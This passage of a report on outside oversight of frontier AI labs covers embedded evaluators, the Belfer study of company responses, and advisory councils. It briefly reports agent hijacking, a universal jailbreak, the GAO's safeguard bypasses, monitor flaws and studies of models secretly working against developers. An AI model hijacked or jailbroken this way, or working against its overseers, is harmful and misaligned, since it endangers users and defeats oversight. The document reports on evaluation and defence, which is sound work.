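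OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the terms at length. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. It will examine whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR may set its own priorities within that run, and it has provisionally agreed with OpenAI on a second assessment of the company's monitors.

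Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Transluce, a research laboratory, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how well its models behave after the final stages of training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI described all this as a first phase and said the work supported the company's commitments under the Accord, the voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed at the White House in September.

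| | Anthropic with METR (15 October) | OpenAI with four assessors (16 November) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six from Apollo; no figures reported for the others |
| Duration | Amodei promised an ongoing arrangement | Four months for Apollo; no dates reported for the others |
| Access to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo may talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved; Transluce also needs approval |
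| Internal messages | Internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors | No access to the company's Slack, according to a critic in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture; METR may dispute a redaction in public | Confidential information, which can include evidence for a conclusion; Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its findings |
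| Publication | METR needs no approval | Apollo will publish two reports; Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what it learns |
| Escalation | No formal route reported | No formal route reported |

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Critics said OpenAI's terms were much weaker than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx objects because employees can point out what an evaluator has failed to ask about, and their everyday messages show what worries them when no inspector is present.

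Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers at least know that something is missing. But a worried employee's undocumented account would reach the public only with OpenAI's agreement.

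Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, said Altman's pledge was an overpromise and that the company was quietly retreating from it. He had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, so he knew how such work went, though he had reason to resent his former employer. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI often approves both the individual researchers and the staff they meet, and that it gives each assessor different terms. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. These interests don't much weaken the criticisms, because many of the restrictions appear in announcements by OpenAI and the assessors. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

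OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

This is partly right. The agreements do cover unreleased models, training data and source code, which hardly any outsider had seen a year earlier. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI deserves credit for choosing credible partners and setting them valuable questions, though he agrees it has not kept Altman's promise. But the lack of an industry standard doesn't explain why OpenAI withheld internal messages or restricted conversations, since the Evaluator Forum had asked for private talks with staff two months before. Anthropic, a competitor,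 had also accepted much looser terms a month earlier.

### Measured against the proposals

Anthropic comes close to meeting the Evaluator Forum's conditions on access. The main gap is that it withholds model architecture, while the forum's letter makes an exception only for data belonging to customers and other third parties. OpenAI does better on the variety of evaluators, with four organisations to Anthropic's one at the highest tier. But all four work on whether models behave as their developers intend and whether safeguards would catch them if they don't. None of the scopes OpenAI has described includes discrimination, privacy or effects on users' mental health. Organisations concerned mainly with present harms have so far gained little from either company's arrangement.

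Goodfire's independence is the hardest to judge. OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but the public shouldn't treat it as an independent check. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their evaluators, and neither arrangement's reported terms include the protection against retaliation that the forum wanted.

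Charnock and colleagues pose seven design questions: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms bind both sides, what they publish and to whom they escalate a concern. Two of the researchers signed the forum's letter, so it is unsurprising that the paper's answers overlap heavily with the forum's conditions. The paper is more specific than the forum about time. It recommends that evaluators be present continuously, because a company's monitoring changes so often that findings soon go out of date, and that they publish a detailed report at least every quarter. METR's arrangement at Anthropic could satisfy this, but Apollo's four months at OpenAI could do so only if OpenAI extends them.

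They also want evaluators to cover at least three subjects: the monitoring of internal agents, the alignment of models (whether a model behaves as intended), and the barriers that limit what an internal agent can reach if monitoring fails. OpenAI's first phase includes monitoring and alignment, but OpenAI has assigned none of its four assessors to examine the barriers directly, a surprising omission after the Hugging Face breach.

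Of the proposed changes, escalation would affect outsiders' influence most. Under the GovAI-led plan, a senior employee would be formally accountable for the company's response to the findings. Serious unresolved concerns would go to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and later perhaps to a government. The company would also publish a list of the recommendations it planned to adopt and report on its progress. It would then have to respond to evaluators, but they still could not block a release.

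### The companies' worries and the evaluators' limits

Companies have reason to be cautious about evaluators working inside their laboratories, who will overhear things unrelated to the assessment and might later join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned devices, separate offices and a waiting period before an evaluator can work for a rival. Some American bank examiners must wait a year before they take a job with a bank they have supervised. Under a similar rule, an evaluator could be less of a risk to trade secrets than an ordinary employee, who may be free to leave for a competitor at once.

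The legal danger, that an evaluator's notes may become evidence in a lawsuit, is harder to remove. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, for instance, a court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report. As long as embedded assessment is voluntary, companies that admit evaluators take on this risk while more secretive competitors avoid it. The GovAI-led paper mentions exit clauses, which would let a company withdraw before publication, as one way to reassure nervous developers. Such a clause would defeat much of the purpose of the assessment, since a company would be most tempted to use it when the findings were bad.

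Evaluators also have too few people. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared its arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but Krell points out that those banks get whole teams backed by decades of established procedure. He expects METR's six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and he would treat their findings as those of a pilot. The investigation at OpenAI supports his view, as three people there had to delegate much of their reading to unreliable AI agents.

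### What METR found out about Anthropic's pace

METR's 5 November report is the best example so far of what deep access can produce. It examined how quickly Anthropic's models are improving and how much of that improvement is due to AI. The work began before the embedded arrangement, and Anthropic treats the two as separate, but METR had similar access. From 12 August to 29 October, it studied internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

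METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this number was very uncertain.

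Outsiders could not see some of this. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times with a model called Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer models that the company had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three whose training finished between July and October. The difference between the two estimates is small compared with the margin of error, but the unreleased models matter more for the shape of the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could explain the data as a single jump with Mythos, after which progress returned to its old rate. He thinks the internal results rule out that explanation.

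Access also let METR discount some of the more dramatic evidence. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the latest internal model made them around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and a faster individual does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. Access also let METR compare the public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report with the private version and other internal data. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

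The finding is directly relevant to Anthropic's own rules, because one of the two tests for a "highly capable" model is whether AI has doubled the pace. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Whether it has may depend on how the policy treats the part of the speed-up that did not come from AI. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for carrying out the policy, said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

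Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. The full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The cuts included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress, such as shortages of data or computing power. METR saw no convincing sign of a major bottleneck within the next 12 months, but it admitted that its view had changed during the assessment and that it might have missed some. METR's researchers also disagreed about parts of the evidence, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Another expert might have interpreted the bottleneck data differently, but outsiders can't see it because of the redactions.

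McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to verify. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to work faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. His argument is plausible, because an explanation of what speeds up AI research is useful to anyone who wants to speed it up. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month and had its own reasons to guard such information. The Evaluator Forum's conditions might not have prevented the redactions, since they allow a company to protect trade secrets and public safety.

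## Whether companies act on what outside evaluators find

A company that receives a bad report from an outside evaluator usually doesn't have to act on it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* found that companies had given an adequate public response to only about one in seven of the significant risks that evaluators had reported. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler published the study on 18 November 2026 through the Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard University.

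### What the researchers counted

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

Many findings don't call for a response, because they are reassuring or don't concern a particular model. The researchers therefore selected adverse findings that rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a credible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks. This left 211 findings, which the researchers called "trackable". Of these, 179 met preset criteria for significant risk.

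They then looked for a "specific and proportionate" response from the company. A response counted only if the company made a specific mitigation (such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access), documented it publicly and said explicitly what had prompted it. The researchers also checked whether policymakers had taken up the 211 trackable findings.

| What the researchers found | Number | Out of | Share |
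|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse findings they could track | 211 | 1,120 findings | 18.8% |
| Trackable findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 | 211 trackable findings | 84.8% |
| Significant risks without a specific and proportionate public response | 154 | 179 significant risks | 86.0% |
| Significant risks with such a response | 25 | 179 significant risks | 14.0% |
| Findings that policymakers took up | 40 | 211 trackable findings | 19.0% |
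| Findings that led to binding action | 1 | 211 trackable findings | 0.5% |

The 86.0% applies only to the 179 significant risks. The same 154 findings are 13.8% of all 1,120, but that figure is a poor measure of how companies behave because most of the 1,120 probably gave them nothing to fix. The policy figures use the larger group of 211, so 19% and 14% don't show that governments respond more often than companies. There was only one case of binding action, which suggests that evaluators can hardly ever count on a government to make a company act on a finding it has ignored.

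The study judges companies by their own frameworks, which is fair to them but limits what it covers. Those frameworks concentrate on severe risks, so the study would usually not count a finding that a model discriminates against some users. Its results therefore reveal little about whether companies listen to the ethics community.

### Silent fixes and other sources of error

The study's main limit is that it counts only public, attributed responses. If a company fixed a fault without announcing it, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, the study records no response. It therefore concludes only that there is "limited public evidence" that developers consistently respond to outside findings.

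Companies probably often fix faults without telling the public. OpenAI says it will keep reports of security flaws confidential, and asks the people who report them not to publicise the details while it works on a fix. This is sensible, because publicity could help attackers, but it doesn't explain why a company would stay silent after fixing the fault. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluators often test a model before launch, and that the company may fix a problem and test again before deciding on release. The public may never hear about a fault fixed at this stage.

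System cards could record such repairs, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that the cards vary greatly in how they describe outsiders' involvement and often omit details of method. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal to the companies. So if a card reports that testing led to a fix, readers can't assume that an outsider found the fault.

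Other errors make companies look more responsive than they are. The study can include only published findings, and evaluators often need a company's permission to publish, so the count would miss any finding that a company both suppressed and ignored. A public response is also only the company's own account of what it did, and the fix it describes may not work.

Unannounced fixes are likely the larger source of error, so companies probably act on more than 14% of significant findings. The true rate would reach half if they had fixed about 65 of the 154 findings that lack a public response, and no public evidence rules that out.

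A company can also have good reasons not to change anything. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results mean much outside the test setting. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, and recommends designs for more valid assessments of frontier models. The study behind the 86% figure counts only mitigations, so a company that answered a finding by publicly explaining why it was wrong would still be included in that figure.

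A better record would list, for each finding, when the company received it, what it decided and why, what it changed, and whether the evaluator had tested the fix. Companies could delay publishing sensitive entries. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes a system that would create part of this record. Independent verification organisations, which are private assessors supervised by an oversight body, would give their full findings, including confidential ones, to both the company and the oversight body. The public would get a statement of what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limitations. The oversight body could also check on fixes that were not disclosed to the public.

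The record should also include reports from people the company did not invite. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, argues that policy debates focus on pre-launch testing by a company's staff or contractors and neglect independent researchers, who can react quickly when a problem appears after launch.

### Differences between companies

An industry-wide rate may hide large differences between companies. But with only 25 adequate responses, a ranking by company, type of risk or type of evaluator would depend on a few cases in each group.

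An earlier study suggests that the differences are real. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept eight voluntary commitments made to the White House in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%. This study also relied on public disclosures, so a company that publishes a lot has an advantage whether or not it behaves better. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework that includes commitments to third-party audits. It also finds that the five recently updated company frameworks, including Anthropic's, sometimes lack genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

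No developer appears to have responded publicly to the Belfer study in the days after it came out. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as a way to validate safety claims, guard against blind spots and increase transparency. A company can accept these aims without promising to act on the results.

### Findings that led to a change

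The clearest documented case concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US federal body that tests models under voluntary agreements, got past the agent's security protections by combining ordinary software flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent. The attack succeeded about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, says that both OpenAI and Anthropic have described "concrete security improvements" resulting from CAISI's work with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

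In April 2026, AISI found a more worrying fault in GPT-5.5. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that would have given ordinary users access to dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own testing confirmed the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyberattack jailbreak. But AISI could not properly test that final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) accepts that the new safeguards might be robust, but objects that the public had only OpenAI's word for it.

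In a third case, METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. There too, the public has only OpenAI's word that the fixes work.

In all three cases, evaluators already working with OpenAI reported a specific fault directly to the company. The faults were in safeguards or the surrounding software, which a company can often repair without retraining the model. A finding that the model itself has a dangerous ability or a tendency to deceive is much harder to address, because the company may have to retrain the model or restrict access to it. The three cases are good evidence that outside evaluators can improve a model's protections. Since none of the findings is known to have delayed a launch, they are weak evidence that evaluators can influence whether a company releases a model.

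The companies gave vaguer replies to a test they had not agreed to. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling their developers, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). In less than 12 hours per chatbot, investigators got past the safeguards of all four and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack. The GAO released its report on the same day as the Belfer study.

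Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, replied to the GAO in writing. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had given investigators any advantage over an ordinary internet search. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its investigation. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) notes that the GAO also accepted that it had run too few trials for statistical significance or for comparisons between platforms. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what investigators had added.

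All four companies described stronger safeguards. OpenAI went furthest, rerunning the requests behind 325 of the responses on GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) notes that nobody had independently verified this result. Outsiders can't easily check the other companies' improvements against the findings either, because the GAO did not disclose which chatbot had produced which plan or how investigators had got past the safeguards. It withheld the methods so that others could not copy them, but this also makes it harder to hold a company to a specific fix.

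### Industries where companies must answer

The Belfer study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that AI companies would respond more consistently if they faced formal mechanisms, like those in the other industries, for giving evaluators access, responding to findings, fixing problems, verifying the fixes and following up later.

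American regulators already combine several of these steps. When the Food and Drug Administration finds serious violations at a food or drug factory, it can send the company a warning letter, which it normally publishes, asking for a reply within 15 working days. The company is asked to list the corrections it has made or explain why it disagrees. The agency can close the case after checking the corrections, or go to court if the company does not make them. A nuclear plant operator that receives a notice of violation may have to explain in writing what it has fixed, what it still has to fix and when it will comply. In transport, the Secretary of Transportation, rather than a company, must answer accident investigators.

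Finance has the closest equivalent to the missing public record. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews the filings of more than 7,400 companies, including each company's annual report at least once every three years, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General (2025). If SEC staff question something in a filing, they write to the company, usually asking for a reply within ten business days. They later publish the correspondence, so outsiders can see what the staff asked and whether the company changed its filing or defended it. The inspector general also audits the review programme. The programme's managers agreed to all three of the inspector general's recommendations and gave estimated dates for corrective action.

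In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel those who break them. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before deployment. If that body could only run tests, companies could ignore its findings as freely as they can ignore METR's. It would need some of FINRA's power to impose penalties, or at least a rule that companies must reply to its findings.

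A duty to respond would also be harder to enforce for AI than for most products. A drug's formula stays the same after approval, but AI companies often update their systems without letting outsiders reassess the risks, as *Frontier AI Auditing* observes. An evaluator might confirm that a safeguard works, and the next update might then weaken it. Companies would therefore need to specify which version their response covers, and evaluators would need a right to retest after major changes.

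## Advisory councils, consultations and citizen panels run by companies

Most people affected by a frontier model have no way to test it, so a psychologist who worries about lonely teenagers, or a user who dislikes how a chatbot handles politics, has to reach the company another way. Developers take outside views through expert councils, public comment on the rules for a model's behaviour, and citizen panels. Governments in Washington, Brussels and Beijing also consult outsiders, but a public authority rather than the company then decides what to do with the answers.

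A company chooses the members of its expert council. Staff brief them about a product, the members give their advice, usually in private, and executives decide. In a public consultation, the company publishes a draft, often with a list of questions, and anyone may comment before a deadline. Staff then read the comments and revise the draft as they see fit. A citizen panel is closer to an opinion poll. The company or a partner asks a sample of the public to propose or rate rules for a model, and staff turn the popular rules into training material or written policy.

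A company that runs an advisory council, consultation or citizen panel chooses the question and may ignore the result. Participants rank as "consulted" on the scale of influence, and they usually have no right to a reply.

### Whom developers consult, and when

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared the benefits that published guidance attributes to consulting outsiders with what developers do. They first reviewed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD and Amnesty International, excluding any written by companies. Twenty-six of the organisations wanted outside involvement to give affected people some power over decisions. The same number hoped it would help developers better understand the setting in which a system would operate, and 22 hoped it would help them foresee more risks.

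The researchers then surveyed 130 people who build AI systems commercially. They asked each person about one particular system so that the answers would reflect experience rather than good intentions. They also interviewed ten of the respondents for about an hour each.

Developers involved end users more often than any other outside group (58% of respondents), followed by domain experts (23%). Both groups can help a company sell its product. While 28% of respondents said their system affected the general public, only 4% had involved the public. Similarly, 32% said their system affected people who do not use it, such as job applicants whose CVs are screened by an employer's software, but 11% had involved such people. Developers who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group.

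Contact also came late. Eight of the ten interviewees said most outside involvement took place in the later stages. The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), which both require something to test. None of the interviewees had worked out a system's purpose with its users or the people it would affect, because management or a customer's management had usually set it already. At that point, outsiders could still improve the interface but could hardly question whether the system should exist.

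Part of the explanation is commercial. Only 11% of respondents said they involved outsiders to give affected people some agency. Eight interviewees saw a possible conflict between their company's commercial interests and what outsiders might tell it. One had found significant risks to a vulnerable group, but his managers cared only about damage to the company's reputation. He also described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

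These figures cover AI developers in general and may not hold for the few companies that build frontier models. Ninety-nine of the respondents came from Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. The interviewees volunteered, and most favoured wider involvement, so their companies may consult outsiders more than is typical. A general-purpose model also has no single purpose that outsiders could help to choose at the start, though a frontier company can still consult them, early or late, on which features to add and how the model should behave.

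### Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution

In 2023, Anthropic let members of the public write principles for training a model. The company trains its Claude models partly with a constitution, a set of written principles. In the method it used then, a model compared two possible answers to a request and picked the one that better fitted a principle, and those choices guided further training. Anthropic's staff had written the earlier principles, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

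For the experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that looks for ways to give the public a say in new technology. They recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region, and asked them what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people vote on each other's statements but cannot reply to them.

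Participants agreed on most statements, although Polis sorted the participants into two groups with somewhat different opinions. The constitution excluded statements that divided the groups, including one that would have had the AI put the common good ahead of individual rights. The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them to suit the training method. About half of the ideas in the finished document overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version emphasised objectivity and accessibility more, and it more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

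Anthropic then trained one model on the public constitution and another on its standard one. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test for social stereotypes across nine categories, including age and disability. This is good evidence that a company can train a model on rules written by the public without making it less capable.

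The public had much less influence on the Claude that customers use. Anthropic kept its own constitution. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added one principle from the experiment, on respect for the rights of people with disabilities, and said where the principle had come from. The experiment had no reported effect on whether or when Anthropic released the model. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the constitution with a much longer document. Anthropic staff wrote it with feedback from outside experts, and the company did not describe any new public vote.

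In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in several countries and compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. It changed some of the rules that differed from those preferences, and postponed or declined other changes.

Whoever runs a panel has considerable power over its result, even with good intentions. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel for policymakers that gave participants more freedom than company panels usually do. Lay people read short stories about harm from generative AI in the news media, then proposed who should do what to prevent it. They could assign a duty to anyone, including AI companies and Congress. A second group rated the proposals by priority and by how far they agreed with them. But an expert on the team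 had already replaced three of the ten top-ranked harms with others that seemed easier to address through policy. The researchers also merged similar proposals and removed those that could not become policy, which left 228. These choices were reasonable, but a company making similar ones about its own product would have a stake in the outcome.

### OpenAI's council and sexual content in ChatGPT

An expert council can raise dangers that outside evaluators' tests often leave out, such as harm to users' mental health. OpenAI introduced a council on that subject on 14 October 2025, after informally consulting many of the council's members for months. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes regular meetings in which researchers in fields such as psychology and human-computer interaction advise staff and ask questions. It states that "we remain responsible for the decisions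 we make", so the advice does not bind the company.

The council had eight members at launch, and OpenAI's page later listed six. None of the original eight specialised in suicide prevention, according to ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025), although a court case had already linked ChatGPT to a teenager's suicide.

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that he had not warned his employees. The company planned to launch this "adult mode" in December 2025, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026.

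The fullest account of the council's advice comes from unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report, which the Hindustan Times republished as *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*. Council members had strong reservations about the plan, but OpenAI told them it was going ahead. When they met the company's representatives in January 2026, they were furious and unanimously opposed. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that children would find ways into sexual chats. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot. The Decoder describes the opposition as a vote, but the Journal reports only that it was unanimous.

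The warning about children was well founded. OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages had at one point mistaken minors for adults about 12% of the time, and roughly 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI replied that its system performed about as well as others in the industry and that none would be foolproof. It planned to allow explicit text but not explicit images, voice or video. Its officials were uncomfortable with banning sexual content for adults, and some staff pointed out that similar arguments had once been used to suppress LGBT content. Altman had also suggested that the feature would bring growth and revenue.

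In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch of its erotic chatbot again, saying other products came first, but it still intended to release it. On 26 March it put the plan on hold indefinitely. The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that the company wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September there was still no launch date, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica.

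The council got the result it wanted, but none of these accounts attributes the decision to it. The Financial Times, which broke the news, attributed it to employees' doubts that the product fitted OpenAI's mission and to investors' view that it offered little profit for the risk to the company's reputation. Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears, investor pushback*, which summarises the newspaper's report, adds that engineers had trouble training the model to write erotica while keeping out illegal material. OpenAI was also dropping other side projects, and closed its video app Sora the same week.

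OpenAI's promised research on emotional attachment matches one of the council's warnings. But staff had also identified emotional overreliance as a danger, so the match doesn't show whose warning the company heeded. The timing also counts against a direct effect, because weeks after the January meeting OpenAI still planned to launch the feature. The council may have helped indirectly, since the Journal published the members' objections in the same month that OpenAI shelved the plan. In that case, the members influenced the decision through a leak to the press after the formal channel had failed.

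### Microsoft's draft code of conduct

Microsoft AI, the division that builds Microsoft's own models, asked for outside comment at a much earlier stage. On 14 September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct and gave the public six weeks to respond. The draft runs to 37 pages (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Microsoft had not yet trained any model on it, and intends the revised code to guide development from 2027.

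Under the draft, models follow the code first, then the policies of the business that runs them, then the user's instructions. Neither businesses nor users can switch off the code's absolute limits, such as the ban on helping with weapons of mass destruction, or its requirement that models accept correction and shutdown. Models must also weigh the harm an answer might do against the drawbacks of refusing a legitimate request.

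Before asking for public comment, Microsoft consulted academics and business partners and held focus groups with members of the public, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). The company then asked for views on individual rules and on the framework as a whole. It asked whether "human flourishing" is a concrete enough idea to evaluate. It also asked how to keep advancing AI while maintaining the necessary safety constraints, a question so broad that Microsoft could reconcile almost any answer with what it already planned. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, gave the more practical example of how a model should treat someone in a sensitive state, in an interview reported in The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*.

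The comment period ended in late October, and Microsoft promised a revised code before the end of the year. Differences between the September draft and the revised code would be weak evidence of public influence, because Microsoft's staff might have made the same changes anyway. To show that the comments mattered, the company would also have to publish them and explain why it accepted or rejected the main ones, which its announced plan does not mention. American agencies that make binding rules generally have to respond to significant comments, and a court can strike down a rule if they don't.

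The consultation also covers only the code, which governs how a model behaves. Microsoft addresses dangerous capabilities in a separate Frontier Governance Framework. A commenter might persuade the company to make its models gentler with distressed users, but that would not affect whether Microsoft releases a model unless it decides to hold back any model that breaks the code.

### Legitimacy without power

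Critics object that companies gain credibility from these exercises without giving up any control. Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, made a similar objection in 1969, when she described citizen participation as a ladder and classed consultation as a form of tokenism, because those consulted have no assurance that anyone will act on their views. Kallina and colleagues cite a review of 80 research articles on software made with outside participants, most of whom had no power to influence a project's core objectives. They also cite an argument that involving people without giving them real authority should not automatically count as ethical progress.

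For example, OpenAI could point to its new expert council on the day Altman announced a feature that the council later opposed unanimously. A parent who read about the council might reasonably have assumed that it had approved the plan.

Defenders can reply that advisers do change products when a company asks them a narrow question early enough. Before OpenAI released parental controls for ChatGPT, it asked several future council members which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. OpenAI says their feedback shaped the tone of those messages. The company is the only source for this, but the claim is easier to believe because it is specific and modest. Anthropic has also credited outsiders with a small change, Claude's principle on disability.

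Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, has both followed and overruled its AI ethics board. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on the cameras, and Axon publicly agreed. In 2022 the board voted against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers, but Axon announced the drones anyway after a school shooting in Texas. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned, and Axon paused the project at about the same time. The public resignations were much harder for the company to ignore than the board's advice.

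The reply is therefore convincing for product details, and sometimes for a whole feature the company has not yet committed to, but weaker for a launch that executives have already announced and expect to make money from. A company could make its council more useful, without giving it a veto, by publishing the members' advice and its own answer before a launch. If OpenAI had done this, parents could have read in January why its advisers opposed adult mode, instead of learning about their opposition from the press in March.

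## Public campaigns and dissent by company staff

Campaigners and employees who have no power to block a release can sometimes make it too damaging for the company. Customers may leave, and investors may decide that a feature earns too little for the trouble it causes, as some OpenAI investors reportedly did about adult mode. A public complaint can also draw the attention of a regulator that can fine the company. Employees have extra leverage because few people know how to train a frontier model and rivals want to hire them.

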